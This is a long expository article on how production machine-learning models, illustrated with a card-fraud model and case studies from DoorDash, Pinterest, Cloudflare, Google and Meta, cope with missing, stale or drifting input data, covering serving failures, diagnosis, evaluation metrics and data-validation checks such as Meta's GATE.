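# Robustness of machine-learning configurations and serving pipelines to missing or drifting input data

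## What a live model receives, and how its inputs go missing or drift

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Many models that businesses use daily take rows of a table as input. A bank's model takes numbers about a payment and returns a probability of fraud; similar models rank advertisements, recommend films or forecast demand. Each number or category in the input is called a feature. The designers choose the features and test the model on historical records, where most values are present. Once the model goes live, other software has to supply the same features for every request. Values can arrive late or not at all, or keep arriving after their meaning has changed.

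Robustness is how well predictions stay useful when inputs go missing or drift. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, cite an international standards report that defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under any condition. No model can meet that standard after losing an informative input, so the practical question is how much a given failure reduces performance.

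### One payment, three sources of data

In a hypothetical example, a customer pays €80 at an online shop, and the card issuer's model must estimate the probability of fraud before the payment goes through. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank's model that reads 87 features and scores about 4.2 million card payments a day, with a limit of 200 milliseconds for each. Roughly 0.08% of those payments are fraudulent. *FeatInsight* (2025) reports a fraud-detection system with 784 features that responds in under 20 milliseconds.

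The invented model reads three feature groups. Features in a group share a source, so they tend to fail together.

The first group, account history, consists of the account's age, its average spending over ninety days, and its number of past disputes. A job computes these values at 2 a.m. every day, so by 2:30 p.m. they are twelve and a half hours old, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Values that track recent activity, such as the number of payments in the last hour, need faster updates. They come from a stream processor, a program that updates counts as payment records arrive. These values are also slightly old. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026) shows that their age is at most L + W + d, where L is the delay before an event reaches the processor, W is the interval between recomputations and d is the delay in reading the result. One feature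 in Rajula's simulation had a 15-second delay and a 10-second interval, so its value was always between 15 and 25 seconds old, plus the reading delay. A thief could make five purchases in ten seconds without being detected by such a count, because none of them would have reached it yet.

The last group is bank data, such as the balance of the customer's current account at another bank. The issuer requests it from an outside provider while the payment is pending. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe a live system of this kind at the payments company Trustly, where each customer's bank acts as a separate outside provider. They also show how tight the time limits are. If the whole answer is due in 300 milliseconds and the system gives up on each attempt after 100, it can retry at most twice,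 and if all three attempts fail, no time is left.

The account history and recent activity are kept in a feature store. *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) describes this as a pair of databases: a large one that supplies training data and a fast one that answers live requests. Serving means reading the features and computing the prediction for a live request. A served feature's coverage is the share of requests for which it has a value, and its staleness is the age of that value, counted from the last event it reflects.

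### Training data and late labels

To train the model, the issuer collects past payments, each with its feature values and a label, fraud or genuine. The feature values should be the ones the model would have read at the moment of payment, but the tables that hold them change. An account with no disputes in March may have two by June, and a training set assembled in June can easily pick up the later number. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends logging the feature values at serving time and training on the saved copies. YouTube's home page improved significantly in quality after its engineers made that switch.

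Without logging, the values in training and in serving can differ even when no component has failed, a problem called training-serving skew. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) traces it to the practice of writing features in one programming language for training and rewriting them in another for serving. The definitions of features can also differ. *OpenMLDB* (2025) gives a case from fraud work at the company Varo, where "account balance" meant the current balance in the live system and the previous day's balance in the data scientists' files.

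Labels also pose a problem because they arrive late. A card issuer usually learns of a fraud when the customer complains, days or weeks after the payment (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) lists a time limit of 120 calendar days for several kinds of fraud dispute, so some complaints may come much later. Until the labels arrive, the issuer cannot directly measure how well the model is doing.

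Some labels never arrive. If the model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was genuine. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from simple delay. A delay unrelated to the model or the label only makes the performance estimate out of date, but the estimate becomes biased when the model's decisions affect which labels arrive. One remedy in Google's rules, described for spam filters, is to let a random 1% of traffic through unfiltered and train on that traffic.

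The issuer retrains the model regularly and saves each version as a snapshot. Even a snapshot saved this morning was trained on labels that took weeks to become final.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what makes them missing. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) formally states the standard definitions. M denotes which features are present and which are absent.

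- Values are *missing completely at random* if M is independent of every feature value and of the outcome. The provider's network drops one call in 500, whoever is paying.
- They are *missing at random*, a misleading name, if M may depend on the values that are present but, given those, not on the absent ones. One bank has slow servers, so balances are missing more often for its customers, and the issuer always knows which bank a customer uses.
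- They are *missing not at random* if M depends on the absent value itself, even after allowing for everything present. A bank returns no balance when the account is overdrawn.

Whether a gap carries information about the outcome also matters for prediction. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk of brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Badly injured patients often cannot answer the question, so injury is more likely when the answer is missing. The probability of the outcome given the values present, P(Y | present X), then differs from the probability given those values and the pattern of gaps, P(Y | present X, M).

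Suppose something similar holds for the fraud model because customers can refuse the bank lookup, and thieves refuse more often. In the training data, 2% of payments lack bank data, and 1% of those are fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of all payments. A model with a missing-value indicator, an extra input that marks when data is missing, will correctly score those payments about ten times higher than average.

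Then the provider has an outage and every payment lacks bank data. The fraud rate among payments with a gap is now the overall rate, 0.1%. Other things being equal, the scores are ten times too high and the issuer starts to block honest customers. The gaps during that hour are unrelated to any customer's balance or intentions, so the textbook classification puts them in its most harmless category. They still cause harm because M no longer means what it meant in training.

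An outage can also produce a pattern that the training data never contained, in which a whole feature group is missing at once. Catoire and colleagues review methods that predict optimally under any of the three mechanisms, given enough data, but those results assume that the live data follow the same distribution as the training data, so they may not hold during such an outage. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) acknowledges that its own method has this limit, because a feature that was always present under the old patterns may be absent when the model is in use. Research on clinical prediction has begun to drop the assumption that the distributions match. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) lets the mechanism differ between development and deployment, which earlier work had not done.

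### When the data shift

A feature can have a value for every request and still mislead. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe how by distinguishing the true features X from the values that the pipeline records. With the outcome Y, this gives three distributions that can change separately.

| Term | What changes | Example in the fraud model |
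|---|---|---|
| Population shift | P(X) | Holiday travel raises the share of foreign payments |
| Pipeline fault | P(recorded X given X) | A software update starts recording amounts in cents instead of euros |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Payments from a customer's own phone become riskier than they were |

The last example has a real counterpart in payment fraud. A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025) found that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making the payment themselves. Such a payment can look entirely normal because it comes from the right device and location.

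Concept drift that leaves the features unchanged cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Solozobov injected shifts into a public set of about 590,000 transactions and monitored them without labels. The monitoring detected every population shift but missed this kind of concept drift.

Population shifts and pipeline faults do show up in the inputs, and there the difficulty is to tell them apart. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses one feature: whether the card made another payment in the last hour. Fraud occurs in 0.2% of payments with such activity and 0.05% of those without, and the model has learned both rates exactly. On a quiet day, half of the usual activity really does disappear. On another day customers behave as usual, but a join fails. A join is the step that matches records from two tables by a shared identifier; here it loses half of the active cards, and the pipeline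 fills in zero for them. Per million payments, the figures are these:

| | Normal day | Quiet day | Failed join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded with recent activity | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Recorded without | 600,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Frauds implied by the scores | 1,100 | 800 | 800 |
| Actual frauds | 1,100 | 800 | 1,100 |

The two abnormal days have identical recorded inputs and scores. On the quiet day the scores are correct and nobody needs to do anything. After the failed join the scores predict 300 too few frauds, and the issuer will not learn this from labels for weeks. When the labels arrive, they will show that the fraud rate among payments recorded without activity has risen from 0.05% to 0.0875%. This looks like concept drift, although the relation between true activity and fraud has not changed. Leest and colleagues make the same argument with a music-streaming service,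 where a failed join can look like users losing interest. Telling a failed join from a real change in behavior requires evidence from the pipeline, such as a flag on every failed join.

Input problems can also start outside the pipeline that computes the features. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point to the serving software, where a timeout can empty a feature, and the business rules around the model, where a new policy can change which cases reach it.

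### Measuring the loss

Studies of these failures mostly report AUC, log loss or normalised entropy. In fraud detection, AUC (the area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Log loss also depends on the size of the scores. It is the average, over all cases, of −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the predicted probability. Normalised entropy divides the log loss by the log loss of always predicting the base rate, which is the overall share of positive cases. *Kunlun* (2026), a paper on ad ranking at Meta, explains that 0 is then perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the base rate.

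In an example with five payments, two are frauds, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three are genuine, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fraud has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a fraud and a genuine payment, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The log loss is 0.432. Always predicting the base rate of 0.4 would give a log loss of 0.673, so normalised entropy is 0.432/0.673 = 0.64.

If a fault halves every score, the order is the same and AUC stays at 0.83, but normalised entropy rises to 0.88. An issuer that blocks payments scoring above 0.45 would have stopped two of the five before the fault and none after it. AUC alone can therefore miss a serious failure when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold or uses them to set a price.

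Tiny differences in normalised entropy can matter in large systems. *SlimPer* (2026), on ranking at Instagram, treats an improvement of about 0.03% as significant, and the largest gain *Kunlun* reports for a whole new model architecture is 0.79%.

### Configuration, and the ways of coping

What happens to the €80 payment during an outage depends largely on decisions made long before. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, uses "configuration" to cover the choice of features, the selection of data, the settings of the learning algorithm, and the processing before and after it. Its examples include a feature that was logged wrongly for a few days and another that does not exist in the live system and needs a substitute. In the broad sense, configuration is everything chosen before deployment, including the model family, the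 length of the training window, the random seed for training, and the encoding of missing values, for example whether an absent bank balance becomes a zero, an average or a special code.

Engineers mainly cope with bad inputs by checking the data before the model uses them, falling back on a simpler model or a stored value, training the model to tolerate gaps, or retraining it on newer data. These approaches are often combined, but they compete for engineers' time. Their advocates disagree about whether ordinary configuration choices already determine how robust a model is, whether a fallback or a tolerant model loses less when inputs fail, and whether to respond to a shift by repairing, retraining, waiting or reverting.

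## What goes wrong while predictions are being served

A broken input can reach a model as a null (a marker that the value is missing), a default such as zero, or an old value. Sometimes the request fails before it reaches the model. A failed request adds to an error count within minutes, but an old value is harder to detect because it looks like any other number.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) groups pipeline failures into six recurring classes, including schema changes, altered sources and infrastructure problems such as expired certificates. The table below follows the fraud model's inputs from the outside provider to the model. The last column assumes that the card issuer has ordinary software alarms for errors, slow responses and failed jobs, but no checks on the data values.

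| Disruption | What the model receives | Would an ordinary alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | A null or a default | Usually, because calls to the provider fail |
| Failed join | A null or a zero for the unmatched records | No, if the job finishes |
| Late batch or stream | The last value computed | If the job fails; often not if it is only slow |
| Old value never evicted from the store | An old value in place of a null | No |
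| Changed schema or units | A null if a column disappears; a wrong number if the units change | Often for a missing column, not for changed units |
| Timeout under load | A null or a default, or no request at all | Only if someone counts the timeouts |
| Wrong model version | Correct inputs, but the wrong model reads them | No, if the model loads |

### From the provider to the model

An outage at the bank-data provider is the easiest of these faults to notice, but it can still be missed because the serving code often catches the error and substitutes a default so that the payment can go ahead. If the default is zero, the model receives the same input as it would for a customer with an empty current account. A small outage may also fail to trigger the alarm. In a system like Trustly's, where each bank is a separate provider, the failure of a bank with 1% of the customers raises the overall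 error rate by at most one percentage point.

A join can fail without raising an error, while the job finishes on time and writes the usual number of rows. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that incorrect join conditions and overly restrictive filters often go undetected for long periods.

Lateness is harder to judge because some delay is normal. If the issuer's 2 a.m. job fails, the account history at 2:30 p.m. is 36.5 hours old instead of 12.5, but the feature store returns it just as quickly. Catching up can also take much longer than the outage. Todd Underwood, who led Google's reliability engineers for machine learning, said on the podcast *Resilience in Action E6* that an eight-hour outage might take from 16 to 200 hours to make up. New data keep arriving during the catch-up, so a pipeline that can process c hours of data per hour clears a backlog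 of H hours in H/(c − 1) hours. For an eight-hour backlog, that gives 16 hours if c is 1.5 and 200 hours if c is 1.04. The features are still stale during the catch-up, but an alarm on failed jobs has already cleared because the job is running again.

Some changes to the format of the data are easier to notice than others. A renamed column tends to stop a job, but a switch from euros to cents makes every amount a hundred times larger while leaving the column's name and type intact. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* notes that the teams who own the source data frequently rename, retype or drop columns without warning.

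The same fault can cause visible errors in one program and go unnoticed in another. On November 18, 2025, a database permissions change at Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic, caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced the feature file for Cloudflare's bot detection, so the file doubled in size and exceeded a hard limit. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software responded with server errors. The older version kept running but gave visitors a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules relied on those scores got false alarms about genuine visitors.

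Timeouts have a similar ambiguity. Dropbox reports that the feature store behind its search product Dash answers 95% of requests within about 25 to 35 milliseconds. A timeout set at the 95th percentile would leave a model without those features in 5% of requests on an ordinary day. With three independent lookups, at least one would time out in 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of requests. Under heavy load the lookups slow down together, so missing features are concentrated in the busiest hours. The timeout also keeps the total response time down, so an alert for slow responses may never fire.

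Predictions can also go wrong when the inputs are correct, because the model itself has changed. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, point out that customers of an outside model provider have no guarantee that a model name will refer to the same system two hours later. The provider may have released a newly trained model or changed the model's standing instructions.

Engineers at Pinterest found a version problem inside a single model, which ranks advertisements by the chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. New versions cut one measure of error by 20–45% in offline tests on historical records, but daily.dev reports that live trials showed no benefit or a loss. The engineers quickly ruled out timeouts and serving failures. sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives two causes: features that differed between training and serving, and a mismatch of versions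 between the model's two halves. One half turns the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each item. The model then compares the two embeddings, which is reliable only if both halves come from the same version. According to the engineers' article, reposted on enggist, fixing both problems closed most of the gap between the system they intended to serve and the one that was running.

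### Noticing a fault and tracing it

An alarm on prediction quality would cover all of these cases, but many teams don't have one. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor their model's performance in production. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of measuring quality on new requests from real users. An alarm also needs a threshold, which works only if the measure is stable when nothing is wrong. Teams can set alarms on the infrastructure instead, but those miss much of what matters.

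As a result, the public often notices first, as Underwood (2021) told reliability engineers in *Nothing to Recommend It*. In his invented example, customers of an online yarn shop complain for several days about "weird" search results and the finance department reports a fall in revenue, but no automated alarm has sounded. The engineers find a stable configuration, a recently trained model, and no skew between training and serving. They then compare 100,000 queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and see that customers now want lighter yarn. The weather has turned warm, and the shop's best supplier of light yarn is out of stock. Nothing in the pipeline or the model has failed, although a broken feature could have produced the same first reports.

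Tracing a symptom to its cause is the challenge that practitioners report most often, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources. Only a few of those sources directly support diagnosing faults across several interacting components. Part of the difficulty, according to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, is that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* found that systems commonly keep a history of code, configuration and table updates, but that this history is separate from the signals that first reveal a problem. An engineer tracing a fault therefore has to connect the two by hand.

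### How DoorDash traced a 4.3% gap

The food-delivery company DoorDash published an unusually detailed diagnosis of this kind in *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025). DoorDash shows advertisements for restaurants on its homepage and charges the advertiser only when a customer places an order. A model predicts the probability of an order, and the advertising auction uses that prediction to rank the restaurants. A new version of the model beat the existing one in offline tests but did worse on live traffic. The new model's offline and online AUC differed by 4.3% in relative terms.

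*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024), an earlier account from the same company, reports that the new version read more than 40 additional features. The live system had never logged these features, so the engineers rebuilt them for training by joining each advertisement shown to a customer with the previous day's feature values. They assumed that the live system would also read the previous day's values. They then ran the model in shadow mode, in which it scores live requests but its scores have no effect.

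The engineers had three hypotheses. The offline pipeline might produce different feature values from the live system. Customers' behavior might have changed, since the training data were three months old by the time of the live test. The serving system might also be unstable, with slow responses or the wrong model version. They provisionally set aside the third hypothesis because the logging service had no obvious outage that week. This was weak evidence, because serving the wrong model version might not disrupt logging.

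To separate the other two hypotheses, the engineers evaluated the new model on September traffic twice, once with the feature values the live system had logged and once with those the offline join produced. They compared the results with an offline test on traffic from June, when they had developed the model. Li and colleagues report each AUC relative to the existing model's AUC in September.

| New model tested on | Source of feature values | AUC relative to the existing model in September |
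|---|---|---|
| June traffic | Offline join | +2.50% |
| September traffic | Offline join | +2.45% |
| September traffic | Live logs | −1.80% |

With the rebuilt features, the new model did almost exactly as well in September as in June. It should have done worse if a change in customers' behavior had caused the gap. Switching to the logged values for September lowered its performance by 4.25%, nearly the whole gap. The existing model's AUC was 0.77% higher in June than in September, a difference too small to explain the loss. Song and colleagues give slightly lower offline figures, +2.1% for June and +2.05% for September, which lead to the same conclusion. Because AUC ignores the size of the scores, the comparison rules out population drift only as a cause of worse ranking.

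The engineers then compared the logged values with the rebuilt ones and found that many of the logged values were stale. The model had been trained on fresher data than the live system could supply, because the feature pipelines took a day or two to run and the uploads added some hours. Most values in use reflected what customers had done two or three days earlier.

The engineers also found old values that should have been removed, which they call cached residuals. DoorDash's online feature store overwrote a value when a new one arrived, but did not promptly remove a value that had no replacement. Suppose a customer ordered from one restaurant six times in the spring and then stopped. By September, the pipeline has no value for that customer's orders there over the past three months. The offline data treat the missing value as zero, but the online store still returns six, so the model gets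 the same input for this lapsed customer as for a regular one.

Song and colleagues assumed that any value more than four days old was a residual. On that assumption, the share of residuals across the ten most important new features ranged from 1.15% to 45.6%, and was highest for a feature describing one customer's dealings with one store over three months. Their figures only loosely support their conclusion that features covering short periods were especially vulnerable. A store feature covering one day had 24.7% residuals, while a store feature covering three months had 34.9%. A short period may affect the harm done by each residual more than the number of residuals. From one day to the next, 35.7% of the one-day feature's values changed, compared with 4% to 11% for the other nine features.

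None of this would have set off an ordinary alarm, because each component was working as designed. Even a monitor for missing values would have wrongly suggested that the data was fine, because the residuals filled gaps, leaving fewer values missing online than offline.

To test the explanation, the engineers built four datasets in which the feature values were one, two, three or four days old, and trained a model on each. The gap between offline and online AUC shrank when they used older values. They proposed two remedies:

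- **Shifting the join dates.** The engineers match the age of the feature values in the training data to the delay in the live system. This works immediately, but it does not deal with cached residuals.
- **Logging the new features online.** The training data then include the stale values and the residuals. The cost is extra infrastructure and a wait while enough logs build up.

The gap fell to 0.76%. Song and colleagues credit the shifted dates alone, whereas Li and colleagues describe a combination of both remedies, so it is unclear how much the logging contributed. The smaller gap also does not mean that DoorDash recovered all the accuracy it had hoped for. Training on older values makes the offline test more realistic and teaches the model how far to rely on such values, but the live system still reads data that are days old, and only a faster pipeline would recover the accuracy lost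 to that delay. In the experiment with four datasets, offline AUC fell as the values aged, most sharply between one day and two.

### How often machine learning is the cause

DoorDash's problems came from slow pipelines and a store that kept old data, both of which could occur in software without a model. A study at Google suggests that this is common. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest continuously running machine-learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the system depends on many computers coordinating their work. Most of the outages did not center on machine learning.

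In the slides for *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, a Google colleague, reports that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, so at least 30% were neither. McGlohon lists the usual causes as releases that engineers had not properly validated, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems.

These figures are old and cover a single company. They come from postmortems, the reports engineers write after an incident, so they omit faults that nobody noticed. A loss of accuracy like DoorDash's, in which every component keeps running, is less likely than a crash to lead to a postmortem. The true share of faults that harm predictions without stopping anything could therefore be considerably higher than a count of outages suggests.

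Drawing on Google's experience, Underwood argued in *SRE for ML* (2021) that once a model is stable, a fall in its quality often comes from scarce computing resources, stalled pipelines or the serving configuration. As a rule of thumb, he said on the podcast, if a team has trained a model every day for two years and today's version is much worse, the infrastructure may be the cause, and if five models from other teams get worse at the same time, it almost certainly is.

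*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey, classifies 38% of the problems as model performance issues and 25% as response time issues. These figures are consistent with the Google result because the survey groups problems by what practitioners notice, whereas Papasian and Underwood grouped outages by cause. The respondents' performance problems stemmed from drift, poor data and previously unseen cases.

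*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services that run large language models. The study covers the cloud services themselves, but applications built on them can have their own input failures, for example when a document search returns nothing or a software tool fails to return a result. The language model may still write a fluent answer without the missing material. Detailed first-hand accounts of such incidents are hard to find.

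## The case for checking data before the model uses it

DoorDash's engineers discovered the stale values in their data only after a live trial had gone badly. Advocates of data validation want to catch such faults earlier by testing each batch of data before a model trains on it or uses it to make predictions. They hold that live models go wrong more often because of their data than because of their design. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that input errors can cancel any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, so data deserve as much care as the algorithm. Colyer reports in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* that Google, their employer, checked petabytes of production data every day.

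Bad data are also common. Models at Meta read tens of thousands of features, and *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that on almost any day a bug has corrupted a few of them. Most of these bugs do no visible harm, because a model can usually lose an unimportant feature without predicting much worse. A useful check therefore has to identify the days when the corruption is bad enough to matter.

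### How a corrupted day reaches the next model

A broken feature harms predictions for as long as the fault lasts, and with recurring training it can also harm them afterwards. Every few hours or days, a job retrains the model on the newest logs, tests the new snapshot on a small part of those logs held back from training, and releases it if it performs well. Finding and fixing a bug often takes longer than the interval between runs, so the model trains on faulty data. The held-back data contain the same fault, so the snapshot passes the test.

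Shankar and colleagues give the example of a Facebook app release in which the audio does not work. Features such as whether the sound is muted then take misleading values for everyone who has installed the update, and models that rank the news feed learn from those values. When engineers repair the audio, the predictions go wrong again because the models have adapted to the fault.

The failed join in the fraud example, which hides the recent activity of half of the active cards, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that labels arrive on the same day, as they do for clicks, and that the model trains on a single day of data. The retrained model then learns the inflated fraud rate of 0.0875%, instead of 0.05%, for payments recorded without activity. Per million payments, the results are these:

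| State of the join | Model | Frauds predicted | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Original | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Failed | Original | 800 | 1,100 |
| Failed | Retrained during the fault | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Repaired | Retrained during the fault | 1,325 | 1,100 |

The validation test covers only the third row, where the predicted total is exactly right. A ranking test might show a small loss, since the recorded feature now separates frauds from genuine payments less well. After the repair, the model applies the inflated rate to 600,000 payments and predicts 225 too many frauds.

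A longer training window reduces the damage. If the model trains on six normal days and one bad one, the excess falls to about 41 frauds. However, an issuer that waits weeks for its fraud labels would train on the bad day long after the repair, when nobody is looking for the fault any more.

Testing the new snapshot on data from an earlier, clean day would expose the problem, because the model would predict 1,325 frauds for that day too. But the test would also reject a model that had correctly learned a real change in behavior.

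### Schema rules and coverage thresholds

The simplest check compares each row with a schema, which gives each column's type, whether its values may be null, and perhaps a loose range, such as no negative ages. Software can propose these rules from a training set. They immediately catch a missing column or text in a numeric field, and they can run on a single live request as easily as on a day's data.

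A loose schema would not catch a switch from euros to cents in the fraud model, because 8,000 is a possible amount in euros. It would also accept the zeros left by a failed join. Tighter limits would catch more, but somebody has to choose them for each feature and revise them as the data change. Meta's infrastructure team had already built checks of this kind. According to Shankar and colleagues, engineers could not keep the rules up to date as data changed and coworkers left, and pipelines with schema checks still had many corruptions. Some teams have no schema to start from, because many data sources come without one, according to the Amazon paper *Deequ – Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2018).

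Coverage thresholds need less knowledge of each feature. Meta encouraged its engineers to set an alert that notified the person on call when a feature's coverage fell by more than 30%. The alert raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some reduced them by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months and the best threshold varied widely between datasets, so the engineers eventually gave up on the method.

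A single threshold works badly partly because it treats very different losses alike. Shankar and colleagues measure a fall in a feature's coverage relative to its average over the past week. A rare feature whose coverage drops from 1% to 0.6% has fallen by 40% and sets off the alert, although only four requests in a thousand have lost a value. A drop from 95% to 70% affects 250 requests in a thousand, but it is a relative fall of only 26%, so it doesn't set off the alert. In a later version of the check, the researchers multiplied each large relative fall by the feature's usual coverage, which gives the rare feature very little weight.

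Where the check runs in the pipeline also matters. Some models cannot handle missing values, so pipelines commonly replace those values with defaults, as the Amazon paper notes. A coverage check that runs after this step will not detect that data was missing.

### Distances between distributions

A check can also compare the distribution of a feature's values with that from an earlier period. For payment amounts, the cumulative distribution gives the share of payments at or below each amount. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two periods' cumulative curves. The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the area between the curves, which equals the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If payments average €80 and the pipeline starts recording them in cents, the Wasserstein distance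 is 7,920, even though coverage has not changed.

The hard part is deciding how large a distance should raise an alarm. Statistical tests check only whether chance could explain the difference, not whether it is large enough to matter. With two samples of a million payments each, the standard KS test at the 5% level flags any gap above about 0.002, and ordinary days differ by more than that. A 5% test also flags about one feature in twenty when nothing has changed, or about 1,000 alarms a day for a model with 20,000 features.

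Shankar and colleagues found that the KS test produced many false alarms at Meta and that Wasserstein-1 did best among the distances they tried. They explain that KS depends on the single largest gap, so a few outliers can trigger an alarm. That explanation fits their version of KS, which appears to compare 99 percentile values, better than the textbook statistic. If 1% of the values become outliers, the textbook statistic can rise by at most 0.01, however extreme they are. The drawback of Wasserstein-1 was that estimating its significance required repeated resampling, which was too slow for more than roughly 10,000 features.

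None of these distances shows whether predictions have become worse. Detectors that track the model's error rate come closer to showing this, but they need labels.

### Comparing a day with many past days

Any comparison also needs a sensible reference period. If customers behave differently at weekends, comparing each day with the previous one raises an alarm every Saturday and Monday. Pooling all past data into one reference hides such patterns. Shankar and colleagues instead store a short summary of each day and compare a new day with many past days separately, which they call partition summarization.

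The simplest version is a rolling bound. If Q(t) is some statistic of a feature on day t, its normal range is

mean of Q(t−1), …, Q(t−7) ± z × standard deviation of the same seven values,

where z sets how unusual a value must be to raise an alarm.

Suppose the bank data's coverage from Monday to Sunday was 96, 97, 96, 97, 96, 91 and 92%. The mean is 95% and the standard deviation is 2.27 points. With z = 3, the lower limit for the next Monday is 95 − 6.8 = 88.2%. A fall to 85% raises an alarm, but a fall to 90% does not, even though coverage was at least 96% on every weekday. This is because the lower weekend values widen the allowed range. The five weekdays alone have a mean of 96.4% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so 90% is about 13 standard deviations below the weekday mean.

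A severe fault widens the range much more. If coverage falls to 60% on Monday, the alarm sounds, but Monday then joins the seven-day window used to judge Tuesday. The mean drops to 89.9%, the standard deviation rises to 12.4 points, and the lower limit falls to 52.7%, so a second day at 60% doesn't trigger the alarm. Removing known bad days from the window prevents this.

### GATE at Meta

None of the adapted methods was precise enough for Meta's engineers, so in 2022 and 2023 Shankar and colleagues developed one called GATE. It adds the grouping of related features to the comparison of days, in four steps:

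1. Each day, GATE computes six statistics for every feature: coverage, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most common value, and Wasserstein distance from the previous day. It converts each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its recent average.
2. It sorts the features into groups whose statistics tend to move together. For this it uses about a month of daily summaries, because the raw data can run to several petabytes a day.
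3. It averages the sizes of the z-scores within each group. With v groups, a day becomes a row of 6v numbers.
4. It measures how far the new row lies from the most similar earlier days without failures, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

The grouping is meant to reduce false alarms. An app may have separate features for watching a video for one, two and five seconds. When viewing habits change, all three shift, and a monitor that treats them separately raises an alarm for each, whereas GATE counts the group once.

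Averaging can also hide a fault. If one feature in a group of fifty is 10 standard deviations from normal and the other 49 are each at 0.5, the group's average is only 0.69. Shankar and colleagues observe that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. The model may lose little if the other 49 carry similar information, but two features whose daily statistics rise and fall together can still carry different information about an individual customer.

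The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines, each with at least 20,000 features and about a month of data. They counted a day as a failure if the model's loss rose, its predictions became miscalibrated, or clicks fell, each by more than a set amount. They set every method's alarm threshold to catch 90% of the failures and measured precision, the share of alarms that corresponded to a real failure. The baseline was an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues that also compares daily summaries but gives every feature equal weight. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times.

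The second pipeline left little room for improvement because 44% to 59% of its days were failures, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count. An alarm every day would have been right about half the time. The first pipeline was more typical of Meta, with failures on 17% to 33% of days, but that is only about five to ten bad days in a month. Clicks can also fall when the data are sound, so the test shows that GATE was better at anticipating bad days, which is slightly different from finding corrupted data.

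GATE also helped with diagnosis at least once. A pipeline's performance had dropped sharply, and after several days nobody had found the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one abnormal statistic. GATE's most abnormal group consisted mostly of audio-related features, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

GATE needs past data to compare with, and during its first week in a new pipeline its alarms looked almost random. Shankar and colleagues suggest simpler checks for that week and for pipelines with few features. A bank's fraud model with 87 features may therefore need only the simpler checks.

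### False alarms and stale models

The main objection to data validation is that its mistakes also do harm. A check that blocks retraining leaves the old snapshot in service. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) stress in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a second paper on GATE, that snapshots at Meta quickly become stale. Blocking too seldom, however, lets broken snapshots through.

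When real corruption is rare, even a fairly good check blocks mostly sound data. Suppose a model retrains daily and its data is badly corrupted one day in thirty. A check that catches 90% of bad days and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will block 3.8 runs a month on average, of which 2.9 were fine. Engineers who see about three false alarms for every real one are likely to stop paying attention to the alerts, as Meta's did.

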